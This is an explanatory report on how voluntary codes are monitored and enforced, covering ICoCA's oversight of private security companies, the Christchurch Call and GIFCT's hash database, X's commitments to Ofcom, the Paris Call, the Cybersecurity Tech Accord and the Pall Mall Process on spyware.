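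### Self-reports and field visits

According to ICoCA's *Monitoring*, the association monitors companies after admission by requiring an annual self-assessment, following news in several languages, visiting sites, and receiving information from more than 40 civil-society organisations.

The self-assessment reveals weaknesses that a company is willing to admit. In the 2021 round, 80% of companies reported a process for identifying harm to human rights, and ICoCA raised the issue with those that did not. About 18% used subcontractors, most of which had never had any connection with ICoCA. The code makes a company responsible for checking its subcontractors, but ICoCA cannot visit or expel a firm that never joined. In April 2026, ICoCA staff still listed overseeing subcontractors as a priority.

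Visits let ICoCA learn things that companies do not report. In July 2022 its staff met nine member companies in Mogadishu, Somalia. They learned that the UN arms embargo was pushing some security firms to buy weapons on the black market. Firms also relied heavily on Ugandan and Kenyan guards, who were recruited through agencies in their home countries and so were at high risk of paying fees and falling into debt bondage. ICoCA still reported that every company it met had shown a clear commitment to human rights, but it did not say whether any of them bought black-market weapons or used these agencies.

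ICoCA also uses its inspection trips to find new members, which gives it less reason to publish bad news. In Mogadishu the team also met four prospective members and several organisations that hire guards. After a visit to South Sudan in November 2021, the number of ICoCA companies there rose from three to five. In March 2026 staff went to Uganda with a film crew to document how ICoCA membership was raising standards on an oil pipeline project.

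ICoCA carried out its first full field review in December 2024, at Barrick's North Mara mine in Tanzania. In a letter that April about alleged violations at the mine, UN human rights experts had mentioned the ICoCA-certified company that held the security contract. ICoCA spoke with guards, mine managers, police, civil-society groups and local residents. It found no credible evidence implicating the company in abuses and concluded that the company's work did not violate the code.

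This was more thorough than a self-assessment, and talking to residents gave ICoCA evidence that the company did not control. However, the review investigated only the private guards, not the public security forces, so it could clear the company without settling whether the alleged violations took place or who committed them. ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to the company and Barrick. The summary in the annual report does not name the security company.

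### A complaint from filing to expulsion

Suppose a guard in Nairobi says her employer, an ICoCA affiliate, has not paid her for three months. Unpaid salaries are a common subject of complaints to ICoCA. She could first use the company's own grievance procedure or go to ICoCA. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* invites complaints from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that someone has broken the code or is about to, so a colleague or a campaign group could also file one.

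ICoCA acknowledges the complaint, keeps the details confidential and takes no action without the consent of the person concerned. This protects a guard who fears losing her job. But if she is too frightened to continue, ICoCA does not act unless it learns of the problem another way.

The secretariat, ICoCA's permanent staff, runs the complaints process. It has to establish whether the accused is a member or affiliate, since ICoCA has no authority over anyone else. It also checks whether each complaint alleges a breach of the code. In the year to October 2025, it counted nine complaints and turned away nine more because they were not about private security companies.

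ICoCA can test the guard's account by making a spot check, looking at the company's self-assessment and asking local civil-society members what they know. If the case points to a breach, the compliance committee can advise the board on what to do. If the company then fails to cooperate in good faith, ICoCA can expel it. ICoCA's yearly figures list only one other ground for expulsion, which is failure to submit the annual self-assessment.

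Expelling the company would not get the guard her wages. ICoCA is a private association, so if the company chooses to leave rather than pay, she has to go to a court or a labour office. Victims of violence face the same problem, and ICoCA concedes that courts have convicted very few companies of complicity in abuses by security providers. In August 2025, ICoCA joined seven other organisations in a project, partly funded by the EU, that helps civil-society groups in six countries document abuses and bring cases to court.

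### The record of complaints and expulsions

The figures below come from ICoCA's *member monitoring 2021 summary* (2022) and *member monitoring 2022 summary* (2023), and from the totals it published for 2023 and 2025. ICoCA counts compliance concerns, which are possible breaches it is following up, separately from complaints. Terminations include affiliates as well as full members.

| Year | Complaints received | Complaints against member companies | Active compliance concerns | Terminations | For missing self-assessment | For not cooperating in good faith | No reason published |
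|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 2024 ICoCA received five complaints. Two were about the use of force and two about working conditions.

ICoCA ended the membership or affiliation of 18 companies in the four years in the table. Three had not submitted their self-assessments, and another three had not cooperated in good faith. The cases of non-cooperation may have involved abuse, since a company might stop answering questions to hide it, but ICoCA did not say what it had been asking about. It published no reason for the other 12, which could include companies that stopped paying their fees, closed down or committed serious misconduct. The tables have no categories for unpaid fees or abuse, and no column for suspensions.

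ICoCA's termination figures for 2025 are also inconsistent. Its annual report lists no terminations for the twelve months to the end of October, but its *Membership Update Q3 2025* (2025) lists two between July and September alone, and the summary for the calendar year lists one. The quarterly update may include companies that left voluntarily. Some running totals do not add up either. The 2021 summary, for instance, lists two complaints alleging a breach of the code that year but a total of zero since ICoCA began.

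The most striking change is in concerns about misconduct by personnel. ICoCA had recorded five in total by the end of 2023 and 15 by the end of 2025. Its membership grew by about two-thirds between October 2022 and October 2025, too little to explain the rise by itself. Guards may have behaved worse, or ICoCA may have become better at detecting misconduct. Its first full field review and its work with local organisations make better detection plausible, but the totals are not enough to establish the cause.

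Across all categories, ICoCA had recorded 39 compliance concerns by the end of 2025. Of these, 13 were active that year, so it had closed at least 26. It might have closed a case because the company corrected the problem, the evidence was too weak or the company left. ICoCA does not report how many cases closed for each reason or how many complainants received a remedy.

### What stays confidential

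A 2019 agreement with the Swiss government protects the confidentiality of ICoCA's documents, which ICoCA says strengthens its independence. Confidentiality also makes it easier for guards to complain and for companies to admit faults. But in its yearly summaries, ICoCA also withholds the names of companies it has expelled and, usually, the reasons for expelling them.

ICoCA's list of current members is public, so a client can see that a company has left but not whether it resigned, forgot a form or mistreated people. A company that loses its place over abuse can present its departure as a business decision, and one that left over a missing form may be unfairly suspected of abuse. In the diamond trade, by contrast, the EU requires recognised trade organisations to publicise expulsions for serious breaches. ICoCA could publish a reason for each termination without identifying the person who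 complained, at least where many people could have made the complaint.

### Does Wagner show that the system has failed?

Wagner, the Russian group whose mercenaries fought beside the Central African army, is the obvious test of these arrangements. In the FDFA interview, Swiss officials were asked whether its conduct called the whole Montreux Document into question. Gabriel Lüchinger replied that private military companies had operated for decades and that particular events had always influenced their regulation. He also said that smaller local companies provide most security services, and that the attention on Wagner was a chance to strengthen national rules.

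In its 2021–22 report, ICoCA urged governments to draw a clear legal line between legitimate security providers and groups that take part in hostilities, and warned that blurring it would increase the risk of abuses and war crimes. On this view, Wagner was never a security company and fell outside the code, which was written for guards.

This is a persuasive defence of the code. Certifying companies that conduct offensives would give them a respectability that few human rights groups would want them to have. Such companies would also have little reason to seek certification. Firms often join ICoCA because clients such as embassies and oil companies require it, but a government that hires fighters for an offensive is unlikely to ask whether they have passed an audit. ICoCA's figures therefore cover only companies that have accepted some oversight, and do not show how other companies behave.

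The same defence does not work for the Montreux Document, which covers military as well as security services. Russia was not among the 17 governments that drafted it, but Part One restates law that applies to Russia anyway. If a state directs or controls a group's fighters, it is responsible for their violations. A government that lets them operate on its territory must do what it can to prevent those violations. The rules therefore cover Wagner, but they are hard to apply when the government that sends the fighters and the government that receives them both want them there, because these states have the most power over the fighters and little wish to use it.

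Guarding may also become harder to distinguish from fighting. ICoCA's report for 2024–25 described security companies' growing use of drones and surveillance tools. Students from the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with ICoCA, recommended widening the definition of a security provider to include technology companies that test military technology in conflict areas. ICoCA said it would continue to consider revising the code. At the April 2026 board meeting, its staff suggested linking their work on veterans who become guards to discussions about armed groups. One director estimated that about 85% of people in the industry are veterans, so a company that sells only guarding may employ many people who know how to fight.

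States are still responsible for dealing with groups that fight for pay. A UN working group, with Switzerland taking part, has been trying to develop an international framework for private military and security companies. The framework would need to attract more governments than the UN convention against mercenaries has.

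## What did online platforms promise in the Christchurch Call, and who checks them?

The Christchurch Call is a voluntary agreement by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its text contains no procedure for checking whether they keep their promises. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), does much of the practical work. In 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, obtained more precise promises from X, which had signed the Call as Twitter.

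### The attack and its copies

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook from a camera he was wearing. Clark (2024), in *After the Christchurch attacks, Twitter made a deal with Jacinda Ardern*, quoted figures from Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister at the time of the attack. The stream lasted almost 17 minutes, and the original footage had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. But Facebook took down 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, while users uploaded one copy every second to YouTube.

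Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call in Paris two months later, on 15 May. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public radio service, listed the companies as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, which belongs to Google.

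### What governments and companies promised

The Christchurch Call has separate lists of promises for governments, for companies and for both together. Governments promised to enforce their existing laws against terrorist content and to make their societies more resistant to extremism, for example through education and fighting inequality. They also promised to encourage news outlets to report attacks without amplifying the attackers' material. They promised only to "consider appropriate action" beyond this, which could mean new regulation, voluntary standards or help for small platforms.

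The companies promised to:

- take specific measures to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, including its "immediate and permanent removal";
- reduce the risk from livestreaming, for instance by identifying streams for review in real time;
- publish their rules on such content, enforce them as a priority and close accounts "where appropriate";
- give users an efficient way to appeal against removals;
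- report regularly to the public on how much of this content they detect and remove;
- review algorithms that may drive users towards it, and change them where this happens.

Governments and companies jointly promised to develop a way to respond quickly after an attack. They also agreed to support research, share technical tools with smaller platforms, cooperate with police investigations and work with civil-society groups.

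The promise to publish reports is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The promise to remove content is harder to check, because the Call does not define terrorist or violent extremist content and sets no deadline in hours for "immediate" removal. A company that leaves a video online for a day can argue that it was still deciding whether the video fell under the Call.

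No clause requires companies to submit their reports to the other supporters. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported that supporters had "virtually no reporting requirements" and that Google and Microsoft were the only companies in a new report on the Call's progress. Axios pointed out that a company could cut its moderation staff and still take credit for signing.

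The Call also names no body that can decide whether a supporter has broken its commitments, and it has no procedure for removing supporters. A company can therefore remain a supporter whatever its record, unless the other supporters agree on a way to exclude it.

### How companies match known footage

GIFCT began in 2017, before the Call, with four member companies, including Twitter. The Call's signatories promised to invest in it and expand it. In September 2019 they announced an overhaul that gave GIFCT more resources and working groups on research, algorithms and data privacy. Jordan Carter, the chief executive of InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet domain, told RNZ that GIFCT was a good institutional home for some of the follow-up work. But InternetNZ's *Christchurch Call progress shows NZ making a difference* argued that civil-society groups and academics should help govern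 GIFCT.

GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that technology companies make up the group's board, while governments and civil society sit on an advisory committee. GIFCT would be in or near the firms' corner of Abbott and Snidal's triangle.

GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a string of numbers that software computes from a file to identify it. Nobody can rebuild the file from its hash. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* explains how members use the hashes.

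Suppose a YouTube moderator finds a video made by an attacker. YouTube computes its hash and, if the video meets GIFCT's criteria, adds the hash to the database without any information about the user who posted it. When someone uploads the video to Discord, Discord's software computes its hash and looks for a match. If it finds one, a human reviewer checks the video and decides what to do under Discord's own rules. GIFCT does not order the removal, and adding a hash does not automatically delete anything on another platform.

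Hashes help platforms find copies, which caused most of the trouble after Christchurch, but they can't catch the first upload of a new video because there is nothing to match it against. Someone can also avoid a match by altering a copy enough. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, or about six per item, probably in part because altered copies need their own hashes. Axios also reported concerns that terrorist groups could use AI tools to get round these systems.

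GIFCT's database originally accepted only material from groups and people on a UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. This excluded the Christchurch video, because the gunman was a white supremacist who was not on the list. In 2019 GIFCT began to accept footage from attackers who recorded or streamed their violence, whatever their ideology. It later added manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2025 the database held 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, almost a third of all those linked to particular attacks.

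Members added about 123,500 hashes to the shared database during 2025, so companies are still sharing material. Whether a larger database means that fewer people see terrorist footage depends on how many platforms check uploads against it and what they do with a match.

GIFCT has entry requirements, which the Call's text lacks. An applicant must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular data on removals and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. GIFCT helps applicants meet these conditions. In 2025 three platforms produced their first transparency reports while working with its advisers, and six made a public commitment to human rights. These changes are modest, but they are easier to link to GIFCT than most changes in the amount of extremist content online.

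### What happens during an attack

Companies and governments had no common procedure for handling the Christchurch livestream. New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, lists three that began operating afterwards: one for the Call's supporters, one for GIFCT's members and one for Europe. The three are linked so that officials and companies can alert each other.

GIFCT revised its procedure in September 2025, and it now has three kinds of response:

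- A perpetrator content incident covers footage that the attacker or an accomplice made, such as a livestream of a murder.
- A digital footprint incident covers an attacker who made no footage of the attack but had a significant online presence.
- An incident advisory covers events where the facts are very unclear or the violence has no obvious end.

GIFCT creates a separate label for hashes of an attacker's footage only when it declares a perpetrator content incident. Its board must formally approve the declaration. GIFCT then reviews the material and alerts its members and the relevant governments. Afterwards it holds a debriefing that includes officials and civil-society groups.

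GIFCT used its procedures 14 times in 2025, up from five in 2024, bringing the total since 2019 to 35. Eight of the 14 cases date from September or later, when the broader framework came in, so the increase does not necessarily mean that attacks became more common. Only two of the 14 led members to share hashes of an attacker's footage, one in Finland and the other near Moscow. GIFCT has since declared perpetrator content incidents in Montreal in June 2026 and in Schongau, Germany, that July, according to its *News & Updates*.

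Axios credited a protocol developed by the Call's supporters with helping to comprehensively remove footage from a 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York. The response to Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 went less well. GIFCT activated its framework that day but did not open a hash label for the attackers' footage. A month later Ardern told Axios that companies had often not deployed the protocols "appropriately" in the preceding weeks, and that some were moderating less than before. She linked this to job and budget cuts. Her criticism is more credible because she co-founded the Call and had reason to defend it.

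### Supporters, advisers and a foundation

The Call gained supporters quickly. MFAT's undated announcement *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call* listed more than 55 governments, the European Commission and 12 online service providers as supporters. The United States was not among the founding governments but joined under President Biden.

Civil-society groups had no part in adopting the original text, and Carter recalled a worry that it would be "a closed-room deal". By September 2019 the Call had an advisory network to represent them and advise on how to carry out the promises. Under the text, civil-society groups may also press for more transparency and help users with appeals, but they have no vote on whether a company has complied. NGOs have more power in ICoCA, where they hold a third of the board's seats.

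OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and the video platform Vimeo joined at a summit in Paris on 10 November 2023. GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content* (2023) described the AI companies as pledging to suppress terrorist content. It was less clear what this required of them, because the Call's promises mostly concern what users upload, share and stream, while an AI company also has to prevent its own model from producing propaganda or instructions for an attack. Ardern proposed to "crowd-source the red-teaming" of AI models, meaning that many outsiders would try to make them produce harmful output. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had a lot to learn about suppressing terrorist content.

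Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, but it does not appear in GIFCT's list of platforms that use the hash database or are connecting to it. Most of those platforms host material that users upload, which the database was built to check.

A unit in the New Zealand prime minister's department helped to run the Call until 2024. The Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* records that the unit's successor, a charity, was registered on 27 May 2024. The New Zealand news site The Spinoff reported that Ardern became the charity's patron and Paul Ash, the government's former coordinator for the Call, its chief executive. When Meta, which owns Facebook, later changed its approach to moderation, Ash said he was confident that the company remained committed to countering terrorist content. The foundation needs companies' cooperation and has no power over them, so it has good reason to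 stay on friendly terms with them.

### X after its change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its 7,500 staff, including experts in content moderation. Clark reported that the people who had made the company's commitments under the Call had left. The following month, New Zealand asked Twitter to remove footage of the mosque attacks that its automated systems had reportedly missed. Ardern said Twitter had told her government that its view on membership had not changed, and added that "time will tell" (The New Daily, 2022). Macron soon announced that Musk had confirmed the company would stay in the Call.

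The footage resurfaced in June 2023, when a New Zealand user found a clip in his recommended posts. He reported it, but Twitter dismissed his complaint and removed the clip only after the NZ Herald contacted officials. The Spinoff's *Alarm at Twitter inaction over videos of Christchurch mosque terrorist attacks* (2023) described another post a week later, which had 150,000 views. Members of an Australian anti-fascist group had reported it two days earlier. Twitter answered The Spinoff's request for comment with a poop emoji. The site also alerted the Call's unit in the prime minister's department, whose officials contacted Twitter, and the poster's account was suspended that afternoon.

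Personal contact between officials and the company therefore still worked, at least for a single post. But in both cases journalists had to alert the officials first, and ordinary users' reports had failed. The footage should also have been among the easiest to catch, since companies had shared hashes of it since 2019 and Twitter was still a GIFCT member. The Call's coordinator could remind Twitter of its promise to remove such content immediately, but he could do nothing more under the text.

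Other decisions were harder to judge against the Call. 1News' *Far-right Austrian has X account reinstated, messaged by Musk* (2024) reported that in March 2024 X restored the account of Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist whom Twitter had banned in 2020. The Christchurch gunman had donated to Sellner's organisation and exchanged emails with him before the attack. Sellner denied any involvement in it. Companies had promised to close accounts only "where appropriate", which left the choice to X, though critics could regard the decision as a retreat from the Call.

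X was still listed as a member of the Call in April 2024, while it was fighting an Australian order to remove footage of a stabbing at a Sydney church. The Khaleej Times, citing The Sunday Times, reported that members of GIFCT worried that same year that X's seat on the board was damaging the group's credibility because of Hamas content on the platform. X left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT's report says X wanted to focus on internal safety work and thanks it for its contributions, without presenting the departure as a penalty.

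### What Ofcom obtained from X

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom began checking in December 2025 whether the largest social media companies had adequate systems for handling reports of illegal hate and terrorist material. In a statement of 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted three public commitments from X. X agreed to review users' reports within set times and to consult experts about its reporting system. X also agreed to block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it found that a banned terrorist organisation was running them.

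| | Christchurch Call | X's commitments to Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Terrorist and violent extremist content, without a definition | Suspected illegal terrorist and hate content that users report through X's UK tool |
| Time limit | "Immediate" removal | Review within 24 hours on average, and within 48 hours for at least 85% of reports |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the public | Data to Ofcom every three months for a year |
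| Territory | No stated limit | United Kingdom |
| Who assesses performance | Nobody named | Ofcom |

These commitments are narrower than the Call but much easier to check. Ofcom can compare X's figures with a numerical target, whereas the Call's coordinator could only object to particular posts. X also had more reason to take these promises seriously, because Ofcom was already investigating it over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok chatbot. But Ofcom's statement set no specific penalty for missing a target.

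Ofcom reported in October 2026 that X's first quarterly figures showed it meeting both time limits. Response times also appeared to have improved since Ofcom examined evidence earlier in the year. But X supplied the figures itself, and Ofcom said it would check them against its own tests. Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal material, and it had received mixed reports about X's work with outside experts.

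This mixed result is partly due to what the commitments cover. The deadlines apply to reviewing a report, so X can meet them by promptly reviewing a post and deciding to leave it online. The commitments also don't cover posts that nobody reports. The regulator's powers are limited too. Rowe reported in *Ofcom hails ‘step forward’ as X agrees 24-hour review* that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thought Ofcom had no "real actionable" power to remove a banned sabotage manual from the internet.

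One quarter of data is too little to show lasting change, but within five months of X's promise, Ofcom could say which parts X appeared to be keeping and which still worried the regulator. The Call has no comparable assessment of X's conduct in the years after Musk bought the company.

### The free-expression objection

A promise to remove content immediately can lead a company to remove too much. A news report, a documentary or a post condemning an attack may contain the same images as propaganda, and image-matching software cannot detect why someone posted them. When companies share hashes, one company's mistake may also spread to the others.

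The Call attaches conditions to the promise to remove content. Companies must act consistently with human rights, including freedom of expression, and let users contest decisions. Supporters must also commit to a free, open and secure internet. Ardern told Axios that this requirement complicated membership for some governments, and that non-democracies could apply the Call's standards without joining.

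GIFCT leaves each decision to the platform, which offers some protection against shared mistakes, but only if reviewers consider the context of a post and do not simply accept the label that came with the hash. Context matters a great deal for glorification of terrorism, which accounts for about three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour. By the end of 2025, only about 2% of all hashes had feedback from other members. Most of that feedback agreed with the original label, but the hashes that received it may not be representative. Independent researchers cannot readily test how many entries are wrong because only GIFCT and participating companies have access to the database.

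X's dispute over footage of the Sydney stabbing raised a separate question about how far one country's rules should reach. X blocked the footage in Australia but argued that removing it worldwide would be overreach. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces its online-safety law, replied that Australians could still watch it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The Call's promise of "permanent removal" has no territorial limit, but the Call gives companies no guidance for when countries disagree about what is illegal. X's promise to Ofcom to block terrorist organisations' accounts applies only in the UK, which avoids the problem but may leave the accounts visible elsewhere.

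## What do the Paris Call and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord require of those who sign?

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord and the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace are voluntary texts from 2018 about conduct online. Technology companies agreed the Accord among themselves, while France launched the Paris Call and opened it to states, companies and civil society. Neither text provides for a monitor, a complaints procedure or expulsion. The Pall Mall Process, a newer British and French initiative, covers companies that sell hacking tools in more detail, but its rules are also voluntary.

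### What the two texts promise

Thirty-four companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Dell and Arm, signed the Tech Accord in April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *The Cybersecurity Tech Accord*. Apple, Google and Amazon were not among the initial signatories, Shaikh noted in the technology publication Wccftech. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued for years for a "digital Geneva Convention", Tech Observer reported.

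The signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord made four main promises:

- to protect all their users and customers from cyberattacks, whoever the attacker is;
- to oppose cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", and not to help governments launch them;
- to give users, customers and developers information and tools to protect themselves;
- to work with one another and with outside researchers, for example by sharing information about threats.

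President Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018. Its organisers called it a "political declaration" in a set of questions and answers, AICGS's *Paris Call FAQ* (2018). Supporters reaffirm that international law applies in cyberspace. In the text on the French Foreign Ministry's website, they also declare themselves willing to work together on nine aims:

1. preventing and recovering from attacks that threaten people or critical infrastructure;
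2. protecting the core systems on which the whole internet depends;
3. resisting foreign interference in elections;
4. preventing online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage;
5. stopping the spread of malicious tools;
6. making digital products and services more secure;
7. improving "cyber hygiene", meaning basic security habits;
8. preventing companies and other non-state actors from "hacking back" at those who attack them;
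9. promoting international norms of responsible behaviour.

Early supporters of the Paris Call included the EU's member states, Japan, Mexico, Morocco and South Korea, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The United States and the EU itself joined in November 2021.

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a separate text with a similar name, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA said the text lacked effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

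### How far the promises go

The Tech Accord's most definite promise is not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises, but the text does not define "innocent". A signatory could help an army disable an enemy's radar and argue that it had harmed no innocent party. It could also store intercepted phone calls for an intelligence agency and argue that storage is not a cyberattack. PC Gamer's *Dozens of tech firms sign pact promising to protect citizens from cyberattacks* noted in 2018 that the pledge did not appear to cover the kind of spying revealed by Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor.

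The signatories, who as a group are also called the Tech Accord, have restated this promise in ways that change its scope. Their website describes a commitment to "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment", so a company that did not know what its customer was doing would have kept its word. When the group launched its seventh annual report, it said the founders had committed "to not participate in offensive cyber operations", which would rule out helping to attack the radar as well. A company accused of a breach could rely on whichever version suited it, since nobody has authority to settle the meaning.

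Two documents from August 2026 are similarly unclear. In a statement on offensive operations, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord said that industry's role "must remain defensive and lawful" and rejected private hacking back. The next day it published *Cyber mercenaries*, a revised set of principles on companies that sell offensive tools to clients who abuse them. *Cyber mercenaries* allows "responsible, risk-based" use of AI-enabled offensive capabilities, with safeguards such as human oversight. The two positions are compatible if companies use these capabilities only to test systems they are authorised to test, but the principles do not set that limit.

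The Paris Call asks for less. Its supporters affirm a "willingness to work together" on the nine aims, which a company can do without having acted on any of them. Even the clause on hacking back, which concerns companies most directly, asks supporters to "take steps" against the practice but contains no pledge by companies to refrain from it.

### Admission, reporting and breaches

| | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Paris Call |
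|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Companies | States, local governments, companies and civil-society groups |
| Supporters at or soon after launch | 34 companies | More than 50 states and at least 130 companies |
| Latest count | About 150 companies (2026) | 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil-society and other organisations, 706 companies (undated) |
| Entry conditions | Be trusted, have high security standards and accept the principles without reservation | None in the text |
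| Reporting | Public reports on the group's progress | None; supporters agreed to meet twice in 2019 |
| Who judges a breach | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Sanction | None in the text | None in the text |

The early Paris Call figures come from the Council of Europe and the latest from the Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*. Because the Call has no entry conditions, the growth in the number of signatories shows that the text is widely acceptable, but not that anyone complies with it.

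The Tech Accord's companies promised to report publicly, and the group has published annual reports. Its *Year 8 Report* (2026) sorts the group's activities under the four promises. Under the promise to protect users, it describes a series of blog posts on AI agents, systems that can act with little supervision. The report covers what the secretariat did, not whether a particular signatory kept its promises. It does not compare how quickly each company repairs security flaws or list the government requests that each has refused.

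The report records no complaint against a signatory, no investigation and no expulsion. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord announced 162 signatories in November 2024, but its 2026 report gives 150 and does not explain the drop, which could be due to mergers, resignations or removals. ICoCA, by contrast, publishes how many memberships it ended.

### What the signatories have produced

The Tech Accord mostly produces statements, events and advice to governments. In early 2026 it urged rich countries to align their cybersecurity rules and called for wider international funding of the programme that catalogues known software flaws. That programme relies heavily on the US government. The Tech Accord has also responded to consultations on the Pall Mall Process.

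At the UN, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord has mostly been limited to commenting. The group's *Announcements* lists a July 2024 call for changes to the new UN cybercrime treaty. More than 70 states signed the treaty in October 2025, and the group still says its scope is too broad. It welcomed a new permanent UN body on state conduct in cyberspace, but objected that the body decides by consensus and may leave little room for companies and civil society.

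The Paris Call produced working groups. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended, among other measures, concrete goals for each group, a liaison hub and platforms for sharing information. The need for such basic measures suggests that the groups were loosely organised.

Evidence that signatories have changed their conduct is harder to find. In its August 2026 principles, the Tech Accord reported that since 2023 technology companies had dismantled servers used by hacking firms, made devices harder to attack, sued some of the worst offenders and warned affected users. But companies have commercial reasons to defend their own products, and the document does not compare signatories with other companies or show that the principles led to any of these actions. The Tech Accord also concedes that these efforts have not slowed the growth of the market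 for hacking tools.

The group also publishes a yearly "thermometer" of international cybersecurity. The 2026 reading was 95°C, on a scale where 100°C marks extensive cyber warfare. The group judged that the situation had worsened since 2025, and the reading fell only because it had revised the scale. The thermometer covers attacks, diplomacy and new technology, so it cannot show whether the signatories behave better than they did in 2018.

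### Spyware in Italy

The Paris Call offers little when a supporting state is accused of misusing hacking tools, as a scandal in Italy shows. In early 2025, members of a migrants' rights group and a local journalist received warnings that someone had targeted their phones with spyware. According to Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*, an Italian official was later reported to have admitted that the intelligence services authorised its use against some of them.

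The supplier, Paragon Solutions, had presented itself as an ethical surveillance company and hired consultants to help write its ethical commitments. It responded to the scandal by cutting ties with its Italian customers, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026) in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*.

Italy was among the EU states that supported the Paris Call at its launch, and so had agreed to work to prevent the spread of malicious tools "intended to cause harm". It could argue that a tool its own services had authorised for security purposes was not malicious, and the Call has no definition that would decide the question. The Call also provided no body to which the people targeted could complain and no procedure for suspending Italy. In November 2026 Italy endorsed new international guidelines for the companies that sell such tools.

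The Italian case tests a state's promise more than a company's. The Tech Accord's 2026 report examines no case in which a signatory's products supported a government's hacking or surveillance. For example, it discusses US and Israeli cyber operations in Iran without saying whether any signatory supplied them.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, information about exploitable software flaws and hackers for hire. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites UK intelligence figures that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities.

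Its first code, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), is voluntary and addresses governments. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market*, it encourages them to set rules for suppliers, clarify when their own agencies may use the tools, strengthen oversight and provide remedies for victims. The code would affect vendors only through the rules each government adopts. Twenty-one governments backed it at its launch in April 2025, and 27 had by November 2026.

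That month, 14 of the 43 governments at a Pall Mall conference endorsed the first guidelines for the companies themselves. According to Martin's (2026) *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, businesses that develop, sell or finance the tools should vet customers, build in technical safeguards and monitor for abuse. They should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and "consider" remedies for victims. Contracts should also forbid customers to resell or transfer the tools without approval, according to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*.

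These guidelines are more specific than anything in the Paris Call or the Tech Accord. An outsider with access to a vendor's files could check whether it had vetted a customer or kept supporting one after reports of abuse. But governments, not vendors, endorsed the guidelines, so no spyware company has promised to follow them by virtue of that endorsement, and there are no penalties. Any pressure on vendors will have to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

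Access Now, a digital rights group, said civil society had wanted the guidelines to go further, with mandatory "kill switches" to disable the tools, more transparency and stronger checks on customers (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). The Record had earlier reported criticism that the participating companies, such as NCC Group and Thales, were not the ones causing concern.

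The 2025 code's record is also discouraging so far. The Tech Accord's 2026 report cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that governments had changed their behaviour after signing. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. This does not by itself breach the code, which is meant to regulate the trade rather than abolish it. Better evidence would require regular reports from governments. The Tech Accord had proposed a standard reporting format before the code's launch, but Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a policy institute, told Starks in November 2026 that there was still no real reporting mechanism.

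### Norm-building or cheap promises?

Defenders of such texts see them as early steps towards firmer rules. The Paris Call included a brief aim about malicious tools. In a joint statement on the French Foreign Ministry's website, France and Britain said that the Pall Mall Process builds on the Call. The Process's guidelines now set out when vendors should stop a sale, so governments that want to regulate vendors have a text they could copy into purchasing contracts or export licences. The French foreign ministry also argued that a voluntary code is not "an optional code", because a government gives its word before its peers, its industries and its citizens.

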